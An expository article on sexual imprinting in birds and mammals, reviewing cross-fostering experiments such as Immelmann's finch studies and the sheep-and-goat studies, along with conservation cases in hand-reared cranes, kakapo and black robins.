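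The closest test of this with another species used guinea pigs. Chicks lived with either another chick or a guinea pig for three weeks, then with the other. The switch weakened their preference for the first companion but did not reverse it. Three weeks is a long time for a chick, so the length of exposure may explain this better than the kind of companion does.

Sound can matter as much as appearance, as Lorenz found with his mallards. Ducklings are predisposed to prefer a mallard mother's call, but this preference depends partly on hearing duckling calls in the egg. Ducklings that had physical contact with other ducklings learned to prefer a hen's call, but those reared alone did not. A foster parent's success may therefore depend on the rest of the brood.

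A bird attached to a foster parent can still live with its own species. *Juvenile Greylag Geese (Anser anser) Discriminate between Individual Siblings* describes a free-flying flock of 150 geese in Austria, about a quarter of them raised by hand. The hand-raised geese had contact with the flock from hatching and joined it fully once they could fly, but remained confident around people for life.

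## How foster parents shape the later choice of a mate

A young bird's attachment to whatever reared it does not determine what it will court as an adult. Bolhuis describes an experiment in which Vidal housed male chicks with an artificial object for fifteen days, starting 1, 16 or 31 days after hatching. The chicks then lived alone until they were tested at five months. Those in the first two groups had become strongly attached to the object, but as cockerels they showed no clear sexual preference between it and an unfamiliar one. Those in the third group had formed no clear attachment to the object, yet they strongly preferred to court it. These chicks learned what a mate looks like later than they learned what to follow.

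### Immelmann's finches

In *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*, the German ethologist Klaus Immelmann studied zebra finches, which come from Australia, and Bengalese finches, a domesticated Asian species. Both hatch helpless, breed all year round in small cages, mature at three or four months and will usually rear each other's young.

Immelmann put eggs or new hatchlings of one species into a nest of the other. When the young became independent, he took them away from their foster parents and kept them in isolation so that they could learn nothing more about either species. Once a male was mature, Immelmann gave him twelve half-hour tests with a choice between females of the two species. Each test used different females, none of them from the male's foster family. Immelmann counted the male's courtship dances and copulations, and timed how long the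 male sat pressed against each female or preened her.

In tests of 68 zebra finches reared by Bengalese finches and 17 Bengalese finches reared by zebra finches, all the males preferred the foster species, some of them exclusively. They usually courted a female of their own species only when the female of the foster species was very inactive. Otherwise they ignored the female of their own species or even attacked her. In tests with dummy females, they did not respond to the dummy of their own species at all.

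The behaviour of the live females makes this result more convincing. Females of the male's own species sometimes approached him as soon as he entered the cage, while females of the foster species mostly tried to avoid him. A male with only a weak preference for the foster species would probably have chosen a female of his own species.

Immelmann also tested whether males acquire the preference by courting. He let four male zebra finches reared by Bengalese finches live with a female of each species from independence until day 90. They first performed their courtship dance between days 61 and 67, and they danced only for the Bengalese female. Like Lorenz's Muscovy drake, they had learned which species to court before they began courting.

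### When the preference forms

To find out when this learning happens, Immelmann moved young zebra finches from their own parents to Bengalese finch nests at different ages. Males moved before day 15 courted Bengalese females as exclusively as males reared by Bengalese finches from the egg. Males moved after day 20 courted only zebra finches. Those moved in between varied, and some courted both species. The males saw no other zebra finches between the move and the tests, so those that preferred zebra finches must have learned the preference before they left their parents. Zebra finches stay in the nest for about three weeks, so some of these males had learned what a mate should look like before they could fly.

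In a second experiment, Immelmann had Bengalese finches rear 14 male zebra finches to independence, then put them in aviaries with other zebra finches for 7 to 122 days, starting at different ages. The seven that joined the zebra finches on day 40 or later still preferred Bengalese females. Of the seven that joined earlier, two courted only zebra finches, one courted both species but preferred zebra finches, and four courted both but preferred Bengalese finches. Immelmann concluded that the sensitive period closes around day 40. Young zebra finches also begin to show fear and aggression towards unfamiliar birds at about that age, and he suspected that the two changes were connected. Fear of new objects similarly helps to end filial imprinting in chicks.

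The two experiments are not fully consistent. Males reared by zebra finch parents for about three weeks still preferred zebra finches after Bengalese foster parents took over. But a male that spent his whole nestling period with Bengalese finches could still change his preference if he met zebra finches before day 40. Either zebra finches are predisposed to learn about their own species, or zebra finch parents somehow make a stronger impression on them. Immelmann tried the opposite transfer, from Bengalese to zebra finch parents, but it succeeded only twice because zebra finches rarely accept large nestlings from other nests.

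Experience after day 20 can also affect the mate preferences of males reared by their own parents. Bischof and Clayton (1991), in *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, cite an experiment in which normally reared males lived with Bengalese finches from day 30 to day 60. The more a male interacted with them, the more likely he was to prefer a Bengalese female later. Even being attacked by them seemed to strengthen the preference. The sensitive period differs between species. Male Japanese quail were most likely to prefer albino females if they had lived with one between days 6 and 15.

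### Is there a bias toward the own species?

Immelmann believed that zebra finches have some unlearned preference for their own species. Part of his evidence was that young males reared by one zebra finch parent and one Bengalese finch parent grew up to court zebra finches. If both parents had given them the same experience, this preference would have to come from the young birds themselves.

The Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate questioned that condition in *Behavioural Differences Between Zebrafinch and Bengalese Finch (Foster) Parents Raising Zebrafinch Offspring*. He watched mixed pairs with their young for the first 55 days. As adults, the young males again preferred zebra finch females, but their zebra finch parent had also spent significantly more time in social contact with them than their Bengalese parent had. This alone does not refute Immelmann, because a nestling with a bias toward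 zebra finches might draw more attention from its zebra finch parent. Ten Cate therefore reduced the zebra finch parent's contact with the young, for example by putting it behind wire mesh, and the males' preference shifted toward Bengalese females. A bias toward zebra finches might still exist, but Bolhuis points out that these results can be explained without one.

The other young in the nest matter too. In 1983 Kruijt, ten Cate and Meeuwissen compared zebra finch males that had grown up with Bengalese parents in broods of different sizes:

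| Zebra finch siblings | Whom the males courted as adults |
|---|---|
| None or one | Bengalese females only |
| Two to four | Many directed at least 5 per cent of their courtship song at a zebra finch female, and some preferred her |

Five per cent is a low threshold, so many males from larger broods may still have strongly preferred Bengalese finches. But Immelmann usually reared his birds in groups of siblings, so some of their apparently inborn interest in zebra finches may have come from growing up together.

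Bischof and Clayton took eleven zebra finch males from their Bengalese foster families at day 40 and found that how much a male had interacted with his siblings did not predict his later preference. Bischof and Clayton suggest that siblings have more influence after independence, when they spend more time with one another and may begin to court. Feeding did seem to matter. In each of the four broods with more than one male, the brother that begged more and got more food from the Bengalese parents later had the stronger preference for Bengalese females. Four broods is a small sample, but brothers make a good comparison because they have the same foster parents.

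### Do females learn in the same way?

Immelmann tested mostly males because their courtship is easier to count. *Sexual imprinting leads to speciation in locally adapted populations* reports sexual imprinting in 15 orders of birds and in both sexes, but some of the best-known experiments seemed to show that females do not learn which mates to prefer.

Schutz (1965) reared mallards with other species. Most of the drakes later tended to mate with the foster species, though a minority chose mallards. The females chose mallard drakes whatever species had reared them, which Schutz took as evidence that they respond innately to their own species. Kruijt objected that Schutz had released the females on a large pond, where mallard drakes reared by mallards were probably courting them, so the females might have just accepted the males that pursued them.

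Kruijt and Bossema tested this idea with wild-type and white mallards. Females mated with the drakes that courted them, regardless of colour. When the experimenters made sure the drakes were equally active, females tended to choose the colour they had grown up with. This shows that a female mallard can learn a colour preference and that male courtship can hide it. Both strains were mallards, however, so the experiment can't rule out an innate preference for mallards over other species.

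Ducklings may also have little chance to learn what males of their foster species look like. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* notes that in most ducks of temperate regions, the drake is absent while the female raises the brood. A female duckling with a foster mother may therefore never see an adult male of that species, although her brothers see an adult female every day.

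Zebra finches are a better test because both parents care for the young. Oetting and Bischof, in *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, had Bengalese finches rear zebra finch females, isolated the females at day 40 and let eleven of them spend one hour with a Bengalese male at day 100. Each female then chose between a male of each species behind one-way mirrors, which kept the males from seeing and courting her. Scores ran from 0 (only the Bengalese male) to 1 (only the zebra finch), based on where she sat and which way she faced. The median was 0.29, so the females had clearly learned something from their foster parents. Others that also met a zebra finch male before the test had no clear preference, so early rearing had not fixed their choice.

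Much of what females learn may be song. Wang, Forstmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning reveals cryptic dialects that explain mate choice in a songbird*, swapped eggs between captive populations of zebra finches. Domesticated birds weighed about 16 grams and birds of more recent wild descent about 12, and their songs also differed slightly. Since young males learn their song, a cross-fostered male could have the body of one population and the song of the other. When the birds grew up and paired freely, partners in the 147 nesting pairs tended to match by the population that had reared them rather than the one they were born to. Females favoured males whose song resembled that of the young birds they had grown up with, which suggests that companions of the same age can matter as much as parents. Birds of the same sex mixed freely, so the preference was specific to mates. Female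 zebra finches do not sing, so Immelmann's males must have recognized females by something other than song.

### Tits and flycatchers in the wild

Caged finches can choose only among the mates an experimenter gives them. Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues moved eggs between the nests of wild birds in woods in southern Norway and recorded which of the young came back and found a mate (*Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild*, 2002).

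| Species | Cross-fostered birds that paired | Control birds that paired |
|---|---|---|
| Great tit | 27% of 11 | 95% of 20 |
| Blue tit | 100% of 17 | 100% of 11 |
| Pied flycatcher | 95% of 19 | 95% of 39 |

The great tits reared by blue tits were about as likely as the controls to reappear the following year (12 per cent of 155 chicks against 13 per cent of 196), so poor survival does not explain why so few of them paired. They may have courted blue tits and been rejected, like the galah that kept nestling up to a pink cockatoo, or other great tits may have rejected them for behaving or singing like blue tits. The fostered blue tits' perfect pairing record does not prove that they learned nothing from their foster parents, because a bird that prefers the foster species may still accept a mate of its own species.

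The flycatchers reared by great tits or blue tits were apparently unaffected in their choice of mate. *Interspecific forced copulations* cites evidence that in this group of flycatchers, females' choice of mate is innate and depends on genes on a sex chromosome. If so, foster parents would have little influence on the choice, at least in females.

### Lambs with goats, kids with sheep

Lambs and kids can learn to prefer another species' company without a foster mother. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) raised 15 male lambs, each in a pen with a male kid, fed from artificial nipples and out of sight of other animals. Another 12 lambs and 12 kids lived in pairs of their own species. At about eight months, each animal spent several hours in a pasture between a small herd of rams and one of male goats. Lambs reared with a kid spent more time near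 the goats than other lambs did, and kids reared with a lamb spent more time near the sheep than other kids did. The goats in the herd were livelier than the rams, and three of the eleven lambs tested from the sheep-only pairs also clearly preferred the goats. Because all the animals were male, the test measured choice of company and not of mates.

In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) studied the influence of a foster mother. Goats reared 21 newborn lambs and sheep reared 18 newborn kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. Unlike Immelmann's finches, which he had kept away from their own species, these animals always lived among both sheep and goats. Some also grew up with a sibling of their own species, and others with one of the foster species. Ordinary lambs and kids lived in the same mixed groups for comparison. Kendrick (2002), in *Is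 having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, explains that this design was meant to separate the mother's influence from that of other companions.

As adults, the animals were tested daily with a choice of tethered males and females of both species. The fostered males socialized and mated almost exclusively with the foster species. A sibling of their own species did not weaken this preference, and a sibling of the foster species did not strengthen it. The animals that were not fostered chose only their own species, although they too had lived with both from birth. Living alongside another species was therefore not enough to create a preference for it, and the bond with the mother seems to have been responsible. The sibling results may not conflict with those from the finches, since a single sibling had no visible effect on the finches either.

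The males would still mate with their own species when they had no alternative. Fostered animals also preferred photographs of the foster species' faces, so at least part of what they had learned was visual. They played and groomed more like the foster species too, but their calls, climbing, browsing and aggression did not change.

Both accounts agree that fostering affected females less than males, but they differ on the females' preferences. Kendrick reports that females ended up choosing equally between the two species, whereas *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that they significantly preferred the foster species, though less strongly than males did. The difference between the sexes grew when the animals later lived only with their own species, as males kept their preference for the foster species while females no longer preferred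 it for mating.

The reason for the sex difference is less clear. Like ducklings, the lambs and kids had a foster mother but no foster father, so daughters had less chance to learn what a male of the foster species looks like. That can't be the whole explanation, because daughters also had a weaker preference than sons for the company of foster-species females. Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently. Castrating males within two days of birth only slightly reduced their preference for the foster species' company, and once given testosterone, they had the same mating preference as intact males. Kendrick therefore suspects that testosterone acts on the male brain before birth.

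In species that learn mate preferences from the parents that raise them, a strong preference for the foster species is most likely in males raised by foster parents from the start. In male zebra finches, the preference is also more likely to be strong if they have no more than one sibling of their own species and meet no other members of it before day 40. Male sheep and goats raised by a foster mother can develop a strong preference without this isolation. Female zebra finches can also learn to prefer the foster species, but a short meeting with a male of their own species is enough to weaken the preference.

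## Whether a learned preference for another species can be reversed

Immelmann tested whether male zebra finches reared by Bengalese finches would still prefer Bengalese females after months or years with their own species. He started with males that had already chosen Bengalese females in his tests and gave them three kinds of long experience with zebra finches. He believed the males had some unlearned preference for zebra finches, so living with zebra finches should have been more likely to change their choice than living with any other species.

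### Years among zebra finches

Five males each lived in an aviary with two to eight zebra finch females and one Bengalese female. All five paired with the Bengalese female. They built nests and helped to incubate eggs, which never hatched because the two species are too distantly related. They ignored the zebra finch females or attacked them near the nest, and still did so after as long as 16 months. But these males always had a Bengalese female to court, so they had little reason to court the zebra finches.

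Nine other males each lived among 15 to 50 zebra finches for between 3 and 34 months, unable to see or hear a Bengalese finch. Immelmann then repeated his twelve half-hour choice tests, and the males preferred Bengalese females as strongly as before.

Even breeding with zebra finches did not reverse the males' preference for Bengalese finches. Breeding would be expected to have more effect than company alone, because zebra finch parents form a strong bond and share the work of building the nest, incubating and feeding the young. Immelmann put 14 males in soundproof chambers, each with one zebra finch female. Most of them eventually "accepted the female as a substitute" and raised young with her, and he could not tell their behaviour as fathers from that of males reared by their own parents. The males spent 3 to 46 months with these females. When they could choose again, they chose Bengalese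 females, even after almost four years and as many as nine broods.

In the breeding chambers, these males mated with females of their own species because no others were available, but they had not come to prefer them. Similarly, Portielje's bittern bred with a female but drove her off whenever his keeper appeared. Bird-keepers often use Bengalese finches to rear species that are hard to breed. According to Immelmann, keepers found that many birds reared this way refused to mate with their own species, at least when a member of the foster species was present. To show that a preference has changed, a researcher has to offer both species again after the long period with one of them.

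### Forty minutes of courtship

All of these males had courted Bengalese females before their time with zebra finches. Their first twelve tests had given them six hours in total with females of both species. Immelmann suspected that this first sexual experience might have made the preference permanent, so he also moved young males straight from their foster parents to aviaries of zebra finches. Those moved on day 40 or later kept their preference without having courted first, so he concluded that courtship was not needed to make it permanent.

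Two 1991 papers, one by Immelmann and colleagues and one by Kruijt and Meeuwissen, pointed to a different conclusion. According to Bischof and Clayton, the zebra finch males in these experiments grew up with Bengalese finches, lived in isolation from day 40, and met no female until they were about 100 days old. Some then spent several months with a zebra finch female. About half of the males whose first sexual encounter was with their own species changed their preference.

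Other males first had a short choice between a Bengalese and a zebra finch female, and all of them courted mainly the Bengalese. Immelmann and colleagues gave them two sessions of 20 minutes, and Kruijt and Meeuwissen gave them three of 30 minutes. More than half of these males then kept their preference for Bengalese females through several months with a zebra finch. "About half changed" and "more than half did not" could describe quite similar results, so the size of the effect is unclear from these summaries. Oetting and Bischof write more strongly that later exposure to a zebra finch no longer altered the preference.

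If forty minutes of courtship can stabilize a preference, six hours should be more than enough. Immelmann's long experiments therefore show how durable a preference is in males that have already courted the foster species. They don't show whether the preference would last in a male that had learned it but never acted on it.

The results for the seven males that moved on day 40 or later are harder to explain. None of them changed preference, and if each had had an even chance of changing, the probability of that would have been only 1 in 128. But a stay in the aviaries could be as short as a week, and zebra finches start courting at about nine weeks. Some of the seven may have left before they courted anyone, and so first courted in the choice tests, where a Bengalese female was present. The seven had also moved straight into a flock, whereas the males in the 1991 experiments had spent two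 months alone before they met a female, and the isolation may have made that meeting more influential.

### Acquisition and consolidation

The 1991 papers proposed that sexual imprinting has two stages. In the first, acquisition, a dependent young bird learns what its parents look like. In the second, consolidation, a male's first courtship experience fixes or alters the early preference. If the female he courts belongs to the species that reared him, the preference becomes stable. If she belongs to another species, what he learns from her can replace at least part of it.

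The 1991 experiments could not show that the first encounter was decisive, because any meeting with a Bengalese female might have had the same effect. The males had also spent far longer with zebra finches than with Bengalese finches. Bischof and Clayton corrected both problems. They used male zebra finches that were raised by either zebra finches or Bengalese finches, and isolated them from day 40 to day 100. Each male then spent seven days with a female of one species, three days alone and seven days with a female of the other. After another week alone, he had three 20-minute tests with unfamiliar females of both species. The score is the share of his song directed at the zebra finch, so 1 means he sang only to zebra finches and 0 means he sang only to Bengalese finches.

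| Reared by | First week with | Second week with | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 1.00 |
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.96 |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.15 |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 0.48 |

The males reared by Bengalese finches had all spent a week with each species, and only the order differed. Those that met the Bengalese female last had a weaker preference for Bengalese finches than those that met her first, so the males did not simply favour whichever female they had met most recently.

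Individual males varied widely around the average of 0.48. Of the ten males in that group, four preferred zebra finches, four preferred Bengalese finches and two had no clear preference. Bischof and Clayton put eleven more males through the same sequence. They report that two preferred zebra finches, six preferred Bengalese finches and two had no clear preference, which leaves one male unaccounted for. Across both groups, half of the males they classified still preferred the foster species despite having first met a female of their own species, so an early encounter of this kind can change a male's preference but does not reliably do so.

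The males' behaviour during the first week may explain part of the difference. The more a male sang to the zebra finch female, the more he later preferred zebra finches, while nothing he did with the Bengalese female in the second week predicted his preference. This fits the idea that courtship consolidates the preference, although a male already more attracted to zebra finches would also have sung to them more. Oetting and Bischof cite later work linking the change to how much the male had learned from his foster parents and how aroused he was at the first meeting. Another arousing situation could apparently have a similar effect to meeting a female.

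A male that had come to prefer his zebra finch companion usually preferred other zebra finches too, so the change was not just an attachment to one cage-mate. Bischof and Clayton also tested the eleven males with the two females they had lived with, and those scores correlated closely with their scores with strangers (a rank correlation of 0.90).

Zebra finch males reared by their own species did not switch their preference when they met a Bengalese female first, though some of them courted Bengalese females as well. Bischof and Clayton take this as a sign that a preference for one's own species is more stable than one for a foster species. But ten Cate found that zebra finch parents spend more time with zebra finch young than Bengalese foster parents do, so these males may just have learned more from their parents.

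Two months of isolation before the first courtship is also unnatural. Bischof and Clayton think the isolation probably magnified the effect of a single meeting, and that several encounters together would normally consolidate the preference. Some of these encounters could be with siblings, which might explain why zebra finch males from larger foster broods court their own species more. By the same reasoning, a bird that keeps living among its foster species, as the fostered galahs did, will probably court that species first and so strengthen the preference it learned in the nest.

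### A slower process in females

Oetting and Bischof looked for the same two stages in 31 female zebra finches reared by Bengalese finches. At day 100, each female spent an hour with a male. Four days later, two of the three groups spent an hour with a male of the other species. All the females then took choice tests, spent four months out of sight of other birds, and took the tests again. About five months after the first meeting, each spent a week with another male before a last set of tests. The table gives each group's median score, based on the females' position in the cage. A score of 1 again means an exclusive preference for zebra finches.

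| Males met for an hour | First tests | After four months | Male met for a week | Last tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengalese | 0.29 | 0.35 | Zebra finch | 0.28 |
| Bengalese, then zebra finch | 0.50 | 0.39 | Bengalese | 0.49 |
| Zebra finch, then Bengalese | 0.59 | 0.40 | Zebra finch | 0.47 |

An hour with a zebra finch male weakened females' preference for Bengalese finches, even when the females had met a Bengalese male first. In males, meeting a Bengalese female first would have protected the preference. Oetting and Bischof conclude that females also consolidate what they learned, but need more than one encounter to do so. They suggest that a female judges a male partly by his nest or territory, and may take longer when he has neither.

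By the last tests, the females had become harder to influence. A week with a zebra finch male had no visible effect on those that had previously met only a Bengalese male. Their preference may have consolidated in the meantime, but their greater age could also explain the result, as Oetting and Bischof acknowledge. The choice tests may also have contributed, since by then each female had spent two hours in sight of a male of each species.

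After four months alone, 16 of the 18 remaining females in the two groups that had met males of both species shifted their preference back toward Bengalese finches, although the shift was statistically clear only in those that had met the zebra finch first. After a week with a male, most shifted toward zebra finches again, even in the group that spent that week with a Bengalese finch. Oetting and Bischof think isolation temporarily upset the balance between what a female had learned from her foster parents and what she had learned as an adult. If so, the later experience had not erased the earlier one. Similarly, chicks that had switched their preference to a second coloured ball returned to the first after three days alone.

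### Females that had never heard a male sing

A female may also grow up without learning what a male sounds like. Erin Wall, Sarah Woolley and their colleagues at McGill University studied this in zebra finches in *Social experiences shape song preference learning independent of developmental exposure to song* (2024). They removed fathers within a week of the chicks hatching, before daughters could memorize their song, and removed brothers before they sang properly. Other females grew up with both parents. As adults, the females spent two weeks living either with a male or with another female behind an opaque barrier, where they could hear the male but not see him.

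The researchers then gave each female two strings to pull, one that played the song of the male she had lived with or overheard and one that played a stranger's song. Females that had lived with a male came to prefer his song, whether or not they had heard song when young, but females that had only overheard him did not. The same recordings were familiar to some females and unfamiliar to others, so the result can't be due to one male singing better.

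McGill University's *The power of face time* (2024) presents the experiment as a challenge to the belief that early experience alone is critical. The experiment does show that adult females can make up for song they missed. But these females did not start with a preference for another species, and all the males were zebra finches. Learning to prefer a partner's song is a much smaller change than learning to prefer a different species.

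The difference between living with a male and only hearing him may help explain other results. While Oetting and Bischof's females were isolated, they could hear zebra finches in the same room for months. Those that had met only a Bengalese male still preferred Bengalese finches, so hearing their own species was evidently not enough to change their preference.

### What happens in the brain

In *ZENK expression in a restricted forebrain area correlates negatively with preference*, Huchzermeyer, Husemann and colleagues (2006) describe the physical basis of sexual imprinting as an irreversible loss of dendritic spines in two areas of the forebrain. Dendritic spines are tiny outgrowths on which a nerve cell receives signals from other cells. If imprinting permanently removes connections between nerve cells, later experience would have fewer left to change, which could explain why it so often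 fails to replace the preference.

Their own experiment measured the activity of ZENK, a gene that nerve cells switch on after being active. In males reared by zebra finches, both areas responded less to a zebra finch female than to a Bengalese female. The researchers also tested males that were reared by Bengalese finches and then spent a week with a zebra finch female at day 100. These males courted both species in a stable ratio that differed from bird to bird. In one of the two areas, their response to a zebra finch female was much stronger than that of males reared by zebra finches, and it tended to be weaker in males with a stronger preference for zebra finches.

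Activity in this area therefore seems to reflect both which species reared a male and which species he now prefers. However, the link with preference was only a tendency, and a correlation with gene activity can't show that the loss of spines makes a preference last. A permanent change in the brain also doesn't mean that a bird must court only one species, since some males had mixed preferences that were also stable.

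### Sheep and goats after three years

Kendrick and colleagues kept the fostered sheep and goats in flocks of only their own species for three years and retested them every year. According to *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences*, the males' preference for the foster species, both as company and as mates, hardly changed. The females came to prefer only their own species as mates within one or two years, although they kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

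The females still chose their own species when both were available, so they had changed their preference rather than merely accepted the males they lived with. According to Kendrick, the males sometimes mated with their own species but chose the foster species when they could, which makes them more like Immelmann's finches.

In the choice tests before they joined those flocks, these males had already had a chance to court and mate with the foster species, as Immelmann's finches had. The females had taken the same tests but changed their preference anyway, so early experience with the foster species does not make a preference permanent in every animal. Nobody knows whether a ram reared by a goat would keep his preference if the first females he courted were sheep. It is also unclear whether sheep and goats have a consolidation stage.

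Price and Tomlinson found a much faster change in the male lambs and kids that they had reared in mixed pairs without a mother. After the first tests, all the animals lived together for five weeks and then in separate pastures with their own species. When Price and Tomlinson retested them after 34 to 90 days there, the lambs reared with kids and the kids reared with lambs no longer differed from others of their own species in the company they chose. The change was more complete in kids retested after at least 57 days. The lambs showed a similar trend, but it could have been due to chance.

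All the cross-reared animals had moved in with their own species, so none remained with the other species for comparison. The first tests were in November and December and the retests from May to early July, so age or season may have contributed to the change. If the change was real, it could have come so much sooner than in Kendrick's males because the animals had no foster mother, or because Price and Tomlinson tested only preference for company, not for mates. But preference for company is not always easier to change than mate preference. Kendrick's females stopped preferring the foster species as mates within two years and were still somewhat drawn to its company after three.

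## Raising birds by hand without making them court people

A mate preference that a bird learns early can persist through years with its own species, so people who hand-rear rare birds try to keep the chicks from learning to court humans. Keepers knew about the problem long before they could prevent it. Heinroth's owls and ravens courted their keepers, and so did Portielje's bittern. Such a bird is tolerable in a zoo, but not in a programme that has only a few dozen birds and wants them to breed in the wild.

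### Walnut, Tex and Sirocco

Walnut, a white-naped crane at a Smithsonian conservation centre in Virginia, was raised by people and as an adult attacked the male cranes that courted her. She accepted her keeper, Chris Crowe, who flapped his arms and danced for her in the breeding season, according to Uliano's *Walnut the white-naped crane that had pleasing, pastoral life and special bond* (2024). Over 15 years he inseminated her with semen from male white-naped cranes, and she had eight offspring before she died in January 2024, aged 42. The Independent's *The strange story of the white-naped crane that fell in love* reports that one year the captive population needed no more of her chicks, but Crowe still courted her five days a week all summer because it kept her happy.

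Tex, a whooping crane that hatched at San Antonio Zoo in 1967, was a more urgent case because her species was so close to extinction. People had to rear her because she was in poor health, and she did not meet another whooping crane until she was nearly adult. Journey North's *Dancing With the Cranes* reports that keepers tried for years to pair her with a male called Canus, but she displayed to the keepers instead and never laid an egg. In 1975 she moved to the International Crane Foundation in Wisconsin, where George Archibald danced with her in the hope that she would lay. She produced a chick in 1982. Artificial insemination works only if the female lays, so both birds also needed a human partner.

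With a male, keepers have to collect semen, which can be harder. Sirocco, a kakapo, is a heavy, flightless, nocturnal parrot from New Zealand that tries to mate with people's heads. Kate McInnes, a government vet, made a rugby helmet covered in dimpled latex and wore it for about three nights in a row. Discover Wildlife's *“The ejaculation helmet was born.” Researchers built a “hat of condoms”* reports that he mounted it for a long time but produced no semen. She got the idea from a similar helmet that reportedly worked with a Mauritius kestrel.

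*Hand-rearing kakapo (Strigops habroptilus), 1997-2005* (Eason and Moorhouse, 2006) describes Sirocco's upbringing in enough detail to compare it with that of other hand-reared kakapo. He lived apart from other kakapo from the age of ten weeks. In his seventh summer he started booming, the call males use to attract females. He called from a display site he had built on the path between the staff hut and the toilet, the only place people regularly visited at night. Staff had already tried, without success, to keep him away by chasing him, throwing water at him and carrying him home.

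Another male, Sinbad, had been alone since he was three weeks old, much earlier than Sirocco, but he is less attracted to people. He occasionally tries to mate with people, but he has also visited other booming males and boomed near them, as young male kakapo normally do. Eason and Moorhouse suspect that the difference comes from how people treated the two birds. Carers encouraged Sirocco to climb on them and play-fight for about an hour each night, whereas Sinbad had only brief contact with people each day.

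Ten other kakapo grew up with two or three other chicks, and none had shown any sexual interest in people when Eason and Moorhouse wrote. But these birds were still too young to court anyone, so they aren't strong evidence for rearing chicks in groups. The only hand-reared birds that had reached sexual maturity were Sirocco, Sinbad and a female, Hoki. Hoki had also been without other kakapo from the age of ten weeks and had spent nearly five years in captivity, yet she mated with two male kakapo. Still, the risk of rearing a chick alone was clear enough, and the Otago Daily Times' *One prominent parrot* reports that staff now rear chicks in groups and leave as many as they can with their mothers.

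The Department of Conservation's *Sirocco the kākāpō conservation superstar* calls him "the kākāpō who thinks he's human". His behaviour shows that he prefers people as mates and, for part of the year, as company, though he returned to his own winter range at the end of each booming season. It doesn't show what he thinks he is.

### Whooping crane eggs in sandhill crane nests

Foster parents of a related species seem to avoid this problem, since the chick never has to see a person. American and Canadian biologists tried this on a large scale with the whooping crane, which had fallen to about 21 birds in 1945. By the 1970s the only wild flock nested in Wood Buffalo National Park in Canada and wintered in Texas, so a single oil spill or hurricane could have destroyed it. The biologists wanted a second flock elsewhere. Whooping cranes usually lay two eggs but rarely raise two chicks, so taking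 one egg from a nest did the wild flock little harm.

From 1975 to 1988, biologists put 289 whooping crane eggs into the nests of sandhill cranes, a smaller and much more common species, at Grays Lake in Idaho. The *Whooping Crane Recovery Plan* (2006) records that 216 eggs came from Wood Buffalo and 73 from captive birds at the Patuxent research centre in Maryland. Of the 289 eggs, 210 hatched, and 84 chicks lived long enough to fly. The young cranes ate what their foster parents ate, followed them to New Mexico for the winter and repeated the journey in later years.

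Most of the birds then died. They flew into power lines and fences, caught avian tuberculosis or were killed by predators, and the flock never had more than 33 birds. The survivors formed no lasting pairs with one another. By the autumn of 1992, females aged 4 to 12 had spent a combined 34 nesting seasons without pairing, though whooping cranes in Canada typically start laying at about four or five.

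The males probably weren't the main problem. In May 1989 biologists put a captive female whooping crane on the territory of one of the fostered males. He called in unison and mated with her. When he moulted and could no longer fly, she left him for a second male, who stayed with her for more than four months. In October the second male set off on migration five times, turning back each time because she could not keep up after six years in captivity, before he finally left without her.

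The fostered females tended to spend the summer far from the males' territories, so between 1986 and 1990 biologists caught 20 whooping cranes at isolated summer sites and released them next to males at Grays Lake. The longest associations lasted two to four months, and the females hardly responded to the males. This is the best evidence that the females' upbringing was at fault, because it rules out the simplest alternative, that they never met a male.

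A small test at the International Crane Foundation had a similar result. Four sandhill cranes reared by cranes of three other species later spent more time with their foster species than with their own when they had a choice. The preference was stronger in the two females than in the two males. Among sheep and goats, fostering affected sons more, so cranes may differ from them, but with two birds of each sex the difference could easily be chance. The test also measured how much time the birds spent with each species, whereas the cranes at Grays Lake had failed to form pairs.

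In 1992 a fostered male whooping crane did breed, but with a sandhill crane. The hybrid chick was probably sterile. Learning from his foster parents could explain his choice, but a crane with few of its own kind around may pair with a more common species anyway. Audubon describes a later male whooping crane that biologists released among sandhills at a Wisconsin refuge so that he could learn from them how to migrate and find food. Other whooping cranes were supposed to join him in the following years. He ended up mating with a sandhill.

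The recovery team recommended ending the egg transfers in 1989. Ellis, Lewis and colleagues (1992), in *Population Recovery of the Whooping Crane with Emphasis on Reintroduction Efforts*, attribute the decision to very high mortality and the lack of breeding. Mortality alone might have been reason enough. Edward Garton, a biometrician at the University of Idaho, had modelled a case in which the fostered females bred as well as those in Canada and first-year birds survived as well. Even with 30 new eggs every year, there would have been only six nesting pairs after 50 years.

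Biologists then tried using the remaining adults of the Grays Lake flock as foster parents for whooping crane chicks, so that the chicks would at least have parents of their own species. The adults and chicks appeared to bond in pens, but the adults left the chicks behind after release. The last wild bird of the flock was dead by the spring of 2002.

### Black robins and tomtits

On the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, cross-fostering helped save the black robin. Only five were left in 1980, and a single female, called Old Blue, was producing young. Don Merton and his team moved robin eggs into the nests of Chatham tomtits, a related small songbird, so that the robins would lay again. Some robins that stayed with tomtits until they were independent sang like tomtits and tried to mate with them. The team therefore began returning chicks to robin nests before they could fly.

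The tomtits did the most laborious part of the rearing, but the young were with robins when they learned whom to court. This timing fits Immelmann's finding that male zebra finches could still switch their preference to their own species if they joined it early enough. Returning the chicks early was not possible at Grays Lake, because there were no breeding whooping cranes to take them and the sandhills had to keep them until winter to teach them where to migrate.

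### How to rear a crane in costume

In costume rearing, people raise chicks while hiding their human form and voice, usually with a puppet shaped like the parent's head. Robert Horwich, an ethologist at the International Crane Foundation, developed the method for cranes in the mid-1980s. *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes* (Lewis, 1999) describes the procedure that grew out of it.

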